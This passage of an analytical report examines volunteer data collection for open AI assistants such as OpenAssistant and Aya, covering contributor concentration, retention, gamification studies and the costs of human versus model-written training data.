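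Singh and colleagues published more detail on Aya, broken down by language. The median language had 15 contributors. In 12 of the 65 languages, the five most active people supplied all the data, and in Zulu and Sindhi one person supplied all of it. In English, there were 130 contributors, 95 of whom spoke it as a second language. The number of contributors poorly predicted the amount of data in a language, because some people wrote far more than others.

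Singh and colleagues' figures also suggest that at least 1,400 of Aya's 2,997 registered users, nearly half, wrote or edited nothing in the languages that Aya released. The mean number of contributors per language was 24.75, which comes to about 1,600 across 65 languages, and the number of separate people must be lower because some worked in several languages. Some of the remaining users may have rated other people's work or contributed in languages with too little data to include. The gap was larger at BigScience, where more than 1,200 people registered but the organisers could trace direct contributions to what the project released from only 365 of them, about 30%.

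The number of registered volunteers overstates how many people contributed. Aya's 204,114 pairs average 68 per registered user but at least 127 per contributor, because many of those who registered contributed none. The lower average is a poor guide for planning a similar collection, since almost nobody contributed close to 68 pairs.

When a few people write much of a dataset, one person's habits can affect a large share of it. Singh and colleagues describe an Aya contributor who made 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Standard Arabic without understanding what a prompt was. This person pasted the beginning of a text as the prompt and the rest as the completion, with no instruction between them. These contributions equal 1.8% of the whole dataset, but in a language with little data, a misunderstanding on that scale could affect most of it.

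Having a few prolific contributors also has advantages. A person who has written 500 replies has had time to learn the guidelines and can answer questions about the work that a newcomer can't. The Zulu data came from one person, and without them there would, in practice, have been none. Relying on so few people does the most harm when the data is meant to record many people's views, as preference data is, because the reward model then learns the tastes of those who had the most time to contribute.

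### How long people stayed

Aya ran for a year, but few people took part throughout. Singh and colleagues report that contributors tended to be very active just after joining and less active over time, though a subgroup kept contributing steadily. On average, people contributed on five days, in 1.3 sessions, so a session was presumably a continuous spell of activity that could span several days. Most people would have had only one.

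A rough calculation shows what this means for the workforce. Averaged over a whole project,

$$\text{people active per day} = \text{new people per day} \times \text{active days per person}.$$

Nearly 3,000 people registered with Aya over eight months, or roughly 12 a day. If each was active on five days, the average for annotators, about 60 people were at work on an average day. The real number was probably lower, because many registered users may never have annotated anything. Aya thus depended on a few dozen people at a time, spread over more than 65 languages, and many languages presumably had nobody at work on a given day.

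By the same equation, organisers can get more work done by doubling the number of recruits or by persuading each recruit to stay for ten days instead of five. Aya had trouble recruiting. Singh and colleagues say that many languages remained short of volunteers despite rigorous outreach.

*Grand Challenges for the Convergence of Computational and Citizen Science Research* (Fortson, Shanley and colleagues, 2026) summarises the views of researchers who work on citizen science, in which volunteers help collect or classify scientific data. It concludes that volunteers need prompt, personal feedback on their work if they are to stay, learn and become more accurate. This is expert opinion from a workshop, not an experimental result. Still, OpenAssistant's volunteers mostly got their feedback as points awarded later, which didn't show them why one reply had ranked below another.

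No comparable retention figures exist for OpenAssistant. Kilcher and colleagues plot the growth in Discord members and GitHub stars, but both are poor measures of activity, because people who lose interest seldom leave the Discord group or remove their star. They also plot changes to the code over time, which are a better sign of continuing work, but these came from around 200 programmers, not the thousands of people who wrote and judged the data.

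### Publicity and the supply of newcomers

A project whose contributors mostly stay for a short time needs a steady supply of new ones. OpenAssistant got its newcomers largely from YouTube, where Kilcher already had an audience. Kilcher and colleagues compare the community's growth with views of videos about OpenAssistant and conclude that particular media events brought in very large numbers of contributors.

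Two curves that rise together are weak evidence that one caused the other, especially in early 2023, when interest in anything resembling ChatGPT was growing every week. The distribution of languages is more persuasive. English and Spanish dominate the dataset. English was expected because the project grew out of English-speaking machine-learning circles. Spanish had no such advantage, and Kilcher and colleagues attribute its prominence to promotion by well-known figures in the Spanish-speaking machine-learning community. Speakers of every language had the same website, points and news about ChatGPT, so promotion is a plausible reason for the difference, though the number of Spanish speakers online must have helped too.

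*Creating a Live, Public Short Message Service Corpus* (2011) describes a project to collect people's text messages for language research. Its organisers emailed researchers in the field to ask for unpaid contributions, and judged this appeal a failure compared with the methods that offered a reward. Another project, sms4science, gathered a large number of messages from unpaid volunteers. It had advertised in the national press and on radio and television, and its contributors didn't have to install software or export their messages. It also held a prize lottery, but the organisers of the failed appeal thought publicity was probably the most important difference.

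OpenAssistant's team knew that attention might not last, and LAION's documentation listed as one of its principles releasing a first working version quickly, "while we still have momentum". That version came out in April 2023 and set off a second wave of publicity. Maguire wrote in *OpenAssistant Storms YouTube!*, a post on the project's blog, that YouTube had been on fire with videos about it, "almost as much as our servers".

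This second wave was probably less useful for data collection than the first. In February, the organisers had asked people to write data for an assistant that didn't exist yet. By the end of April, viewers who clicked through from a video could chat with the assistant without writing a reply for the dataset. These visitors increased the load on the servers whether or not they contributed.

Publicity also fades quickly in this field because something newer is always coming out. Linåker and colleagues cite research on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, which describes developers as "nomadic" because they gather around a new model and soon move on to the next. Developers who download models differ from volunteers who write replies, but in 2023 OpenAssistant was recruiting many of its volunteers from the audience for AI news, which also moves on quickly.

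Publicity therefore brings in a lot of work for a short time and very little afterwards. If a video brings in 1,000 people who each contribute on five days, the project gains 5,000 days of contributions, most of them in the first few weeks if activity falls off as it did in Aya. Activity then returns to roughly its earlier level unless another video follows. Departures on this scale don't necessarily mean that anything has gone wrong. Among Wikipedia's administrators, who tend to stay far longer, Asikin-Garmager and colleagues found that departure rates had been largely stable since 2018. The number of administrators fell on almost two-thirds of the most active Wikipedias, mainly because too few new ones replaced those who left.

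### Glad to have helped, and gone

Both the questionnaire and the records show that these projects had a core of committed contributors. Most of the people who answered the questionnaire on Discord had probably done more than their share of the work, so it's not surprising that they spoke well of it.

The surveys and activity records seem to conflict over everyone else, since 96% of people said they were glad to have contributed, yet most volunteers did little. One reason is that the satisfaction figures come from OpenAssistant and the best retention figures from Aya, and no one has published both for the same group of people. Another is that the statement "I'm glad I have contributed" is about the past, so a person can sincerely agree with it without intending to write another reply. Somebody who believes in open AI might write 20 good answers, feel that they have done their part, and stop.

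Alternatively, the people who left may have been bored or annoyed, and the questionnaire missed them. If people left because they felt they had done enough, better tasks would do little to keep them, and organisers would have to keep finding new volunteers. If they left because reviewing strangers' messages was dull, better tasks or faster feedback might have kept some of them. The 90 or more respondents who were glad without having enjoyed the tasks lend some support to the first explanation, but they were all still close enough to the project to see the announcement. The team had planned to email every registered user, which would have been a better test if some of the people who had left were willing to answer.

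## Whether points, badges and leaderboards change what volunteers do

OpenAssistant and Aya both gave points and showed leaderboards, and volunteers did a great deal of work for both. That doesn't mean the rewards caused the work, since the same people might have done as much, and done it as well, without them. A list of top scorers doesn't show whether they would have, because somebody who writes 500 replies purely out of belief in open AI also ends up at the top.

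OpenAssistant could have tested whether scores changed what volunteers did by hiding them from a random half of its new accounts and comparing the two halves, but its organisers published no such test. The closest evidence comes from Aya, which changed its scoring partway through. Better-controlled evidence comes from studies of gamification (the use of points, levels, badges or leaderboards in work that is not a game) and symbolic awards in image tagging, on Wikipedia and on the code-hosting site GitHub.

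### Aya starts to score quality

About halfway through the project, Singh and colleagues introduced the Aya Score, which combined the amount of a person's work with other volunteers' opinion of it:

$$\text{Score} = \max(0,\ \hat{Q}-3)\times E \;+\; \frac{T_+}{T}\times C.$$

Here $E$ is the number of existing pairs the person edited, and $C$ is the number of original pairs the person wrote. $\hat{Q}$ is the average rating that reviewers gave the edits, on a scale from 1 (much worse than before the edit) to 5 (much better), where 3 means no noticeable difference. $T$ is the number of the person's original pairs that received feedback, and $T_+$ is the number that received positive feedback.

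Suppose a volunteer makes 100 edits with an average rating of 3.5 and writes 50 original pairs, of which reviewers approve 80%. The score is $0.5 \times 100 + 0.8 \times 50 = 90$. If the same volunteer makes only 60 edits but averages 4.5, the score rises to $1.5 \times 60 + 40 = 130$. Volunteers earn nothing for their edits if, on average, those edits don't improve the text.

The formula still favoured editing over writing, since a perfect edit earned two points and an approved original earned one. It also rewarded improvement rather than the quality of the finished text. Turning a one-word machine translation into a paragraph was an easy way to get a 5, while correcting one wrong date in a good answer might get a 3 or 4. The formula depended on reviewers too, and in Zulu and Sindhi, where one person supplied all the data, there may have been nobody to give a rating.

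After the score appeared, volunteers submitted more original pairs and more edits, and their completions became markedly longer. Singh and colleagues present this as the score's impact. What the comparison establishes is that something changed at about that time. Several other things could have produced the same rise:

- Aya added Google accounts as a way to sign in, after which registrations jumped in several new countries.
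- Contributors could earn certificates and specially designed clothing at 500, 1,000 and 5,000 contributions.
- The organisers ran sprints and short challenges, and a Discord bot named the day's top ten contributors and counted down the days until collection ended.
- One guideline that accompanied the score urged people to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs.

Outside events also affected the totals. Burmese began with 35 motivated volunteers, but their contributions stopped suddenly because of civil war in Myanmar. No group of volunteers worked under the old scoring while others used the new one, so nobody can separate the new score's effect from these other influences. The organisers could have made a reasonable comparison with almost no extra effort by introducing the new score in half of the languages a month before the rest.

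The guideline to write longer answers is probably the best explanation for the extra length. A change in the mix of edits and original pairs could also have shifted the average length without anyone writing differently.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers aren't necessarily better. They found a weak correlation, 0.27, between the combined length of a prompt and completion and the share of reviewers who approved it, which means length accounts for about 7% of the variation in approval. Even this may overstate the value of length, because the reviewers had the same guidelines as the writers and so had reason to approve of full sentences.

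One of the dataset's Portuguese prompts asks for the capital of the Brazilian state of Bahia. The completion correctly answers Salvador, then mentions the city's founding in 1549, its time as Brazil's first capital and its colonial architecture. A model trained on such replies may learn to write more naturally, but someone who only wanted the city's name has to read three extra facts, any of which could be wrong.

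### Tagging abstract paintings

The controlled experiment closest to writing assistant data is on labelling images. In *Towards understanding the effects of individual gamification elements on intrinsic motivation*, Mekler, Brühlmann and colleagues (2017) asked 273 people to tag 15 abstract paintings with words for their emotional content. Each painting appeared for five seconds before a text box replaced it. The software randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of the site.

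One version of the tagging task had no rewards. Another gave 100 points per tag, though the points couldn't be exchanged for anything. A third added a progress bar, with new levels at 1,000, 3,000, 6,000 and 10,000 points. The fourth had a leaderboard with four invented rivals, whose scores were fixed at those same numbers so that everybody had the same chance of overtaking them. Participants didn't know the rivals were invented.

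The averages below combine two personality groups that the paper reports separately.

| Version | People | Tags per person | Tag quality (1 to 3) | Intrinsic motivation (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewards | 68 | 54 | 1.44 | 4.8 |
| Points | 75 | 64 | 1.39 | 4.5 |
| Levels | 65 | 73 | 1.44 | 4.8 |
| Leaderboard | 65 | 76 | 1.42 | 4.8 |

Points alone raised output by about 19%, levels by 35% and the leaderboard by 39%. The differences in quality and in intrinsic motivation were small enough to be due to chance. Mekler and colleagues suggest that levels and leaderboards did better than points because they gave people a target. The leaderboard raised output only slightly more than levels did, so the apparent presence of rivals may have added little.

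An earlier tagging experiment by Mekler's team gave a slightly more favourable result. *Gamification Absolved?* (Gamification Research Network, 2014) reports that people who saw points, levels or a leaderboard entered a smaller proportion of nonsensical tags, such as "the", than people who saw none. The quality ratings in the 2017 experiment couldn't have shown this effect, because the researchers removed nonsensical tags before rating. So rewards may reduce the most careless work without making acceptable work better. The effect on quality may be larger in paid work. *Measuring the Effect of “Bottom-Up” Gamification* cites research by Feyisetan and colleagues in which gamification made crowdsourced image labelling cheaper and more accurate.

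The 39% gain may be a poor forecast for OpenAssistant. The study took about 22 minutes, and a leaderboard may lose its appeal once it is no longer new. A person tagging for a higher score can add another word in a few seconds, while a good reply to a medical question might take half an hour, much of it spent looking things up. The study's invented leaderboard was also unusually easy for beginners to climb, since they reached the bottom place with ten tags and the top with 100. OpenAssistant's newcomers competed with real people, some of whom contributed enormous amounts, although the daily and weekly boards gave them a better chance than the all-time one.

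### Awards on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors are more like OpenAssistant's volunteers. They write for free, mostly under pseudonyms, for a product that anyone can use. They can give each other barnstars, small picture awards that appear on the recipient's user page.

In *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, Restivo and van de Rijt (2012) randomly sampled 200 people from the most productive 1% of active editors on the English Wikipedia, none of whom had ever received a barnstar. They gave one to 100 of them, chosen at random, and watched all 200 for 90 days. Five recipients made no edits in that time, compared with 14 people in the other group. Twelve recipients got at least one barnstar from someone else, compared with two people in the other group.

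Restivo and van de Rijt put the gain in median productivity at 60%. Barnstar recipients' cumulative edits reached 2.94 times their total for the 30 days before the experiment, compared with 2.21 times for the other editors, a ratio of only 1.33. The 60% appears if both numbers include the earlier 30 days, since $(2.94-1)/(2.21-1) = 1.60$. On either reading, the barnstar reduced a decline that occurred in both groups, because editors who kept up their earlier pace would have made three times as many edits in 90 days as in 30.

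The best evidence on newcomers comes from *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (Gallus, 2017), which reports an experiment on the German-language Wikipedia between September 2012 and July 2013. Each month, around 3,000 people edited an article for the first time. Gallus removed vandals, advertisers and anyone who had not made at least two edits spread over five days or more, which left about 370. A random 150 of them received an "Edelweiss with Star", a picture and a message on their discussion page, and had their pseudonyms listed on the award's page.

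Over eleven months, 1,617 newcomers received an award and 2,390 comparable newcomers did not. In the following month, 42% of the recipients made at least one edit, against 35% of the others, or about one additional active person for every 14 awards. When Gallus counted only edits to articles, the figures were 36% and 32%, so part of the gain came from other activity, such as discussion. Recipients remained more likely to be active in each of the next four quarters, even though the award was a picture with no cash value.

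These awards differed from OpenAssistant's points in ways that probably matter. They arrived unannounced and appeared to come from people who had noticed the recipient's work. There was no published rule for earning one, so nobody could get an Edelweiss by making 50 careless edits. The message also mentioned that more than 4,000 newcomers had joined that month, which implied that the recipient had stood out. If a project sent the same message automatically to every new account, people would presumably soon stop valuing it.

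Gallus's screening would also have excluded anyone who wrote a single prompt for OpenAssistant and never came back, so we can't tell from the experiment whether awards bring back people who left after one visit.

### GitHub removes a counter

Until 19 May 2016, GitHub profiles showed a programmer's longest run of consecutive days with a contribution, and the length of the current run. GitHub removed both numbers without warning. In *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020) used the change to study 433,138 developers.

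Long streaks became much rarer. Among streaks of at least 14 days that began in early 2016, 4.4% exceeded 100 days, compared with 2.0% of those that began a year later. Developers also became less likely to do the bare minimum. Within streaks of 60 days or more, the share of days with exactly one contribution fell from 36% to 32%. Before the change, such days were most common towards the end of long streaks, when people had the most to lose by missing a day.

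GitHub removed the counters for everybody, so there was no control group. But nobody had expected the change, so developers couldn't have adjusted in advance. Moldon and colleagues also repeated their analysis of weekend work with false dates for the removal. None of the earlier weeks they tried gave as large a drop as the real one, though some later weeks did. The drop was tiny over the longer run. Weekend contributions fell from 21.88% of the total in the year before the removal to 21.79% in the year after, with a somewhat larger fall among developers who kept long streaks.

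The streak counters seem to have worked partly because developers compared themselves with friends. Before the counters' removal, 38.6% of developers who had achieved a streak of at least eight days were connected to another such developer, and a year later 26.5% were. Streaks had become less common overall, but this clustering weakened even after Moldon and colleagues adjusted for that decline.

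More than 1,600 developers in the data had taken up public challenges to code for 100 days in a row. When the counter disappeared, some gave up, but others continued without it to 100 days and stopped before reaching 105. They wanted to meet their own goal and had no reason to continue after that.

Moldon and colleagues doubt that contributions made only to keep a streak going were useful. That seems right, but they didn't measure the quality of the code. OpenAssistant's software also recorded each person's streak of active days. If volunteers cared about their streaks, the easiest way to keep them going would have been to label one short message a day, without writing any replies.

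### Can rewards displace interest in the work?

Some psychologists worry that rewarding people for a task can leave them less willing to do it than if they had never been offered a reward. Economists call this effect crowding out. For example, someone starts answering questions on a site because they are interesting, but after the site introduces points, gradually comes to see the points as the reason for answering. When the points lose their novelty or the site removes them, the person stops, even though the questions are as interesting as before.

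Self-determination theory, as Mekler and colleagues summarise it, holds that feedback supports intrinsic motivation when people take it as information that they are doing well and still feel free to do as they like. It damages motivation when they feel controlled by it. The same leaderboard could make one volunteer feel capable, because it shows that reviewers liked an answer, and make another feel obliged to log in on a Sunday to stay in tenth place.

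The main evidence that rewards can reduce intrinsic motivation is a 1999 meta-analysis by Deci, Koestner and Ryan, which found this effect for certain kinds of reward. Mekler and colleagues also cite a study by Hanus and Fox suggesting that gamification can have the same effect in some circumstances. That study took place in a classroom, where students may already feel controlled. Points ought to feel less controlling to volunteers, because they are free to leave.

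Paying volunteers may be riskier than giving them points. Gallus cites research in which small payments produced less effort than no payment, and argues that awards are less likely than payments to displace people's own motives, especially when they come as a surprise after the work is done. A reward that nobody expected can't have been the reason for the work. OpenAssistant's volunteers, however, knew in advance that each task would earn points.

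The best evidence against the worry that points reduce intrinsic motivation comes from the tagging experiments, where people who saw points, levels or leaderboards reported about as much of it as people who didn't. In *Gamification Considered Harmful?* (2014), Mekler concluded that these elements were a viable way to encourage particular behaviour, but called for more research on how the setting affects motivation.

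However, finding no significant difference does not rule out harm. In the 2017 data, the group with points alone scored about 0.3 lower on the seven-point motivation scale than the group with no rewards. A rough 95% interval, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from about 0.8 lower to 0.2 higher. A modest loss of interest would fit these results as well as no loss would. The researchers also asked about motivation straight after the task, while people still had their final scores in mind. A direct test of displacement would involve taking the points away and checking who carried on.

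GitHub removed its counters, but the resulting decline in activity doesn't prove displacement. People who respond to a reward will do less of the rewarded activity when it is removed. Displacement would mean that they ended up doing less than if there had never been a reward. Moldon and colleagues cite earlier work in which users returned to their previous habits after a company removed gamification from its internal social network. This suggests that the rewards had a temporary effect and did no lasting damage.

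For assistant data, the risk also depends on the task. Points could in principle have spoiled the pleasure that many OpenAssistant volunteers took in writing replies. Reviewing may have been less enjoyable to begin with, which would leave less pleasure for points to spoil. This is a reason to award points for reviewing and use them sparingly for writing, but OpenAssistant offered large bonuses for popular replies.

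### Different people want different rewards

An average effect can hide opposite reactions. Moldon and colleagues cite a study of one platform where some users were eager to collect points, some were content with a moderate score, and others weren't interested. Gallus notes that information about rank discourages people in some experiments. People near the top can also lose interest if a site tells them they have done more than average, because they may decide they have done enough.

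More recent work on language data hasn't settled how much these differences matter. *Dia-Lingle* (Sun, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which people rewrite standard sentences in their own dialect, and a computer guesses where they come from and shows its guess on a map. The sentences get harder as players progress. Most of the 18 people who tested the game liked the difficulty levels, but they had mixed opinions on whether they would use it often, and some wanted points or competition to keep them interested longer. The test didn't include a version without the game elements, so it measured whether people liked the design, not whether it produced more data.

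Players in the closer observations most disliked a wrong guess about their first sentence, which made them doubt the system. An OpenAssistant volunteer might have reacted similarly if their careful first answer ranked below a fluent but mistaken one.

### What this suggests for assistant replies

Points and leaderboards probably got people to do more work in a session. The tagging experiments support this fairly well, and levels or rankings that set a reachable target should have a larger effect than a score alone. They probably help most with short tasks, such as labelling, ranking and writing opening prompts, because people can do one more on impulse. A gain of 35 to 39% seems too much to expect for full assistant replies.

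Rewards may be more useful for directing effort than for increasing it. The single-contribution days on GitHub suggest that people will do whatever is counted. Moldon and colleagues also cite research on Stack Overflow, where users changed their behaviour markedly as they approached the threshold for a badge and soon returned to old habits. OpenAssistant's developers used this tendency sensibly when they cut the points for prompts. But rewards need to be tied to the right measure. Aya's certificates and clothing depended on the number of contributions, and the person who submitted 3,684 of them without understanding what a prompt was had passed the first two milestones.

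None of these experiments found that rewards for volume improve the quality of work that is already acceptable, though they may discourage nonsense. OpenAssistant, with its deferred points, and Aya, with the Aya Score, tried to do better by rewarding contributors for work that other volunteers approved of, but no one has tested either system against a control group. If these systems work, volunteers should produce more of what reviewers approve of, which at Aya was to some extent longer text.

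Ranking is even harder to reward, because there is usually no correct answer to check against. OpenAssistant's count of "good" rankings probably favoured agreement with the consensus. Suppose a chemist sees that the most popular of three answers contains a dangerous error. The chemist would get more credit for guessing how others will rank the answers than for ranking that one last. A volunteer who cares about the count therefore has a reason to guess, and the preference data then loses the chemist's better-informed ranking.

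Specific feedback might help more than a better formula. Mekler's participants could see from their tag counts how much they had done but not how well, which the researchers give as one reason they found no effect on people's sense of competence. Fortson and colleagues recommend using language models to coach citizen-science volunteers as they work. In a project that wants human-written replies, though, volunteers who follow a model's advice may start to write like the model.

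Of the ways to retain volunteers, personal recognition has the best evidence, which comes from large or well-randomised experiments that lasted months. The points in OpenAssistant and Aya had little in common with an Edelweiss, an award from the Wikipedia community. Aya's daily Discord message naming the top ten contributors was closer, but it recognised people who were already very active that day.

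Even a good award scheme would have kept only a small fraction of the people who left. About 12% of new editors passed Gallus's screening. If the same share of OpenAssistant's 13,500 volunteers had qualified, about 1,650 people would have been eligible, and a gain of seven percentage points would have kept about 115 more of them active the following month. An award scheme might still have been worthwhile, because people who return after several days are more likely to become regulars than those who try the site once.

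Barnstars for the heaviest contributors could have yielded more text for less effort, if they had responded as Wikipedia's top 1% of contributors did. The awards would also have made the dataset depend even more on a few people, which harms preference data more than it harms demonstrations.

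## Why OpenAssistant stopped: its organisers' accounts and the price of substitutes

OpenAssistant's organisers said they closed it because servers and moderation took too much effort, the founders had other commitments, and too few people were able and willing to take over. Another possible explanation is that language models could by then write assistant data for almost nothing. The prices make this plausible, but no one on the team is known to have given it as a reason, and the first cheap datasets appeared about seven months before the closure.

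### What the organisers said

According to Willison's summary of Kilcher's closing video of 24 October 2023, the team considered the project a success because other groups had trained models on its dataset, and stopped because of the overhead of infrastructure and moderation. The moderators were volunteers, so much of that overhead must have been time as well as money.

A member of the team was blunter in *The Biggest Problem with Open Assistant Right Now*, a thread on the project's GitHub page, writing that "all founding team members had other obligations (jobs, companies, other projects)" and that too few qualified volunteers wanted to contribute to the project or manage it. The team member invited anyone who wanted to revive OpenAssistant to get in touch, but the project stayed closed, so presumably nobody suitable did.

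A project with 13,500 volunteers could still run out of people with the skills to maintain it. Most people can rank two replies in their own language, but far fewer can repair a web application, keep a chatbot running on rented processors or organise moderators across 35 languages. People with those skills tend to have demanding jobs. Kilcher, for example, was chief technology officer of DeepJudge, a Swiss company that makes software for lawyers, and had a YouTube channel with more than 230,000 subscribers.

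In a Super Data Science Podcast interview released on 21 November 2023, Kilcher put more weight on timing. He called the period after ChatGPT's release "a really special time", when people were ready to contribute and the team tried to make the most of it. Since then, he said, people had lost interest and moved on. He didn't treat this as a failure, because anyone could now train a model and the data was what would last.

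Kilcher also said in the interview that the project was still collecting data, even though the interview appeared four weeks after a video announcing the project's end. The podcast may have recorded it earlier, or the site may have stayed open while the team prepared its final dataset. Either way, some people seem to have kept contributing until close to the end.

A separate GitHub post defended the closure in similar terms. It argued that OpenAssistant had met its core goals and that many contributors had lost interest after doing a great deal of work, so it made sense to stop and leave the project as a template for others.

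### Signs of a slowdown before the closure

The project's GitHub issue list provides a rough check on these accounts. GitHub numbers bug reports, feature requests and proposed code changes in one sequence, so the gap between two numbers shows how many items people opened in between. The list gives dates for several items from the second half of 2023, and the repository dates from 13 December 2022.

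| Period | Items opened | Items per day |
|---|---|---|
| 13 December 2022 to 24 July 2023 | about 3,600 | 16 |
| 24 July to 20 August | 60 | 2.2 |
| 20 August to 17 September | 28 | 1.0 |
| 17 September to 28 October | 29 | 0.7 |

By late summer, people were opening new items at less than a tenth of the earlier average rate. Some decline was natural, because a new project creates many small jobs that a working one doesn't need. But OpenAssistant still had problems to fix. On 24 July, a user reported that the site was showing volunteers messages they had already answered, a fault that wastes the time of the people the project most needed to keep. The report was still open after the closing video.

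These numbers cover work on the software and do not directly measure how many replies people were writing. They fit the team member's complaint about a lack of qualified volunteers better than any general claim about the 13,500 volunteers. They also show that development began slowing at least three months before the announcement.

### Complaints about silence and leadership

The user JuliaBonita opened the GitHub thread in the weeks before Kilcher's video, when the project's followers could see that something was wrong but had heard little. JuliaBonita argued that OpenAssistant's main problem was leadership, not money, because funding goes to leaders who explain their difficulties and offer a realistic plan. On its homepage, the project had talked of creating a "revolution". JuliaBonita wrote that silence after months of enthusiasm was encouraging rumours of a scam or a corporate buyout,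 and would make people hesitate to give time to the next open project.

Another user, andrewm4894, who had helped with the project, agreed that communication had been poor but found the attack unfair. This user replied that funding such a project was difficult and expensive, and that nearly everyone involved was a volunteer with a job. Kilcher had also posted a notice on Discord on 28 September. JuliaBonita answered that probably less than 1% of the people who cared about OpenAssistant were on Discord. That figure was a guess, but a notice on the homepage would have reached more people.

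Both sides of the argument therefore agreed that the team had communicated badly. It's harder to blame the closure on this, because development had slowed by late July, well before the complaint, and founders who are short of time will probably post few updates. But the project may have missed its best chance of finding successors by staying silent. The invitation to take over appeared as a reply to a complaint, after the decision to close. An appeal on the homepage in the spring, when many visitors were arriving from YouTube, would have been much more likely to reach a capable manager.

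People in the thread also disagreed about what OpenAssistant was for. The organisers saw the dataset as the main achievement, and it was safely online. JuliaBonita rejected the suggestion that the project had only ever meant to build a dataset, and the project's stated aim of an assistant anyone could use supports that objection. Another commenter had a graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory and believed running the assistant would take at least 24. LAION acknowledges in its FAQ that even its smallest models, with 7 billion parameters, were challenging to run on consumer hardware. Most users therefore lost the assistant when the hosted chat closed, even though they could still download the models.

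### What the organisers had to keep running

Hosting a chatbot costs much more than collecting text. A collection site needs a web server and a database, while a chatbot also needs graphics processors available at all hours. Each new user adds to the bill, even if they never write a reply for the dataset.

OpenAssistant had no income from users to cover these costs. In an early post about the project's architecture, LAION's team wrote that it was still considering options for hosting the models. Companies later donated most of what the project needed. Kilcher and colleagues thank Redmond AI for computing power to train the models, Stability AI and Hugging Face for computing power to run them, and Weights & Biases for experiment-tracking software. These donations may have left the organisers with fairly small costs of their own, but the public chat depended on companies that could stop donating.

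The Stanford team behind *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) ran into the same difficulty. Although their training data cost less than \$500, they later took down the public demo they had announced, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters.

Hosting costs can explain why OpenAssistant closed its chat, but not why it stopped collecting data, since it could have kept the collection site open without the chat. Moderation explains that better. Someone has to watch for spam, answer reports and cover each language, and this work doesn't shrink in proportion when fewer people contribute.

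The organisers don't seem to have published a budget, so this example uses an invented figure. Suppose maintenance and moderation took 200 hours a month, however many people contributed. The project gathered about 40,000 messages a month in the four months before its release in April 2023, so the overhead would have been 18 seconds per message. If contributions fell to 2,000 a month, it would rise to six minutes, perhaps longer than many of the messages took to write.

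Two of the reasons the organisers gave are linked, because falling interest can make overhead impossible to justify even if the overhead stays the same. This explains why they might close a project that some people still wanted to contribute to.

### Cheap model-written data came first

Kilcher recalled in the podcast interview that when ChatGPT appeared, around the time OpenAssistant began, some people were already suggesting using it to create training data. This soon became cheap enough for almost anyone to try.

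On 1 March 2023, OpenAI announced in *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* that developers could use the model behind ChatGPT for \$0.002 per thousand tokens, a tenth of what it charged for its existing GPT-3.5 models. The company said it had cut the cost of running ChatGPT by 90% since December.

Taori and colleagues released Alpaca on 13 March. They started with 175 human-written pairs of instructions and answers, gave some of these as examples to text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and had it write more. The resulting 52,000 examples cost less than \$500. At the price OpenAI had announced twelve days earlier for its newer model, the same number of tokens would have cost less than \$50. Synthetic data like this, taken from a stronger model to train a weaker one, is called distilled data.

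Vicuna followed on 30 March. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), its developers collected about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on the website ShareGPT. They didn't have to pay anyone to write prompts or generate replies, and training the 13-billion-parameter version cost about \$300.

Synthetic preference data on a comparable scale came later. In *UltraFeedback*, published in October 2023, Cui, Yuan and colleagues collected 63,967 prompts and had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one. GPT-4 then scored the answers from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It scored all four answers to a prompt together, which made the scores more consistent. This produced 340,025 pairs of answers with a preference between them, while the researchers counted 17,966 such pairs in OpenAssistant's first dataset.

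Hugging Face released Zephyr, a small open model trained on distilled data, that same autumn. Lewis Tunstall, the Zephyr paper's first author, had contributed to OpenAssistant.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 December 2022 | OpenAssistant's code repository opens |
| 5 February 2023 | OpenAssistant appeals for volunteers |
| 1 March | OpenAI cuts the price of GPT-3.5 to a tenth |
| 13 March | Alpaca |
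| 30 March | Vicuna |
| 15 April | OpenAssistant releases its models and data |
| October | UltraFeedback, followed by Zephyr in the same autumn |
| 24 October | Kilcher announces OpenAssistant's closure |

This order of events fits poorly with the theory that distilled data made OpenAssistant pointless. Cheap demonstrations were available by March, but the team still published its dataset in April and went on collecting. UltraFeedback and Zephyr came too late to explain a slowdown that had begun by July.

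A weaker form of the theory is still plausible, because people don't abandon months of work the moment a cheaper method appears, and the method may need time to improve. Lambert judges in *Synthetic Data & Distillation* that GPT-3.5-class models were not reliable enough to generate or check training data. In his account, synthetic data became useful with GPT-4-class models, and within a year or two models were far better than people at writing answers. So there was a good case in March 2023 for having people write demonstrations, but by October there was more reason to doubt that another year of collection was worthwhile.

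### \$470,000 of labour or \$42 of tokens

How much would it have cost to pay for the volunteers' work, and how much to have a model write the replies? Both estimates need assumptions. Suppose each of the 625,000 tasks took three minutes on average, which allows for quick labels as well as long replies, and that a paid worker would have earned \$15 an hour. The labour would then have cost

$$625{,}000 \times \frac{3}{60}\ \text{hours} \times \$15 = \$468{,}750.$$

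For the model, suppose each of the 69,614 assistant messages were 300 tokens long. At OpenAI's March 2023 price, generating that much text would have cost

$$69{,}614 \times 300 \times \frac{\$0.002}{1{,}000} \approx \$42.$$

The length is a reasonable guess, since Cui and colleagues report average replies of 221 tokens in OpenAssistant's data and 305 in their own. The three-minute figure is much less certain.

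However, the two totals cover different work. The larger includes writing prompts, reviewing and ranking, while the smaller covers only generating replies. The smaller total excludes the tokens in the prompts, which OpenAI also charged for. The table below gives some alternatives, using Cui and colleagues' average prompt length of 168 tokens for OpenAssistant.

| Work | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
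| All volunteer tasks, paid | 3 minutes each, \$15 an hour | \$468,750 |
| All volunteer tasks, paid | 1 minute each, \$15 an hour | \$156,250 |
| Writing assistant replies only, paid | 10 minutes each, \$15 an hour | about \$174,000 |
| Generating replies only | 300 tokens each | \$42 |
| Generating replies, with prompts charged | 468 tokens each | \$65 |

Even in the fairest comparison, between the third and fifth rows, people cost more than 2,600 times as much as the model. No plausible change to the assumptions would close that gap. If people wrote a reply every minute, they would still cost more than 200 times as much.

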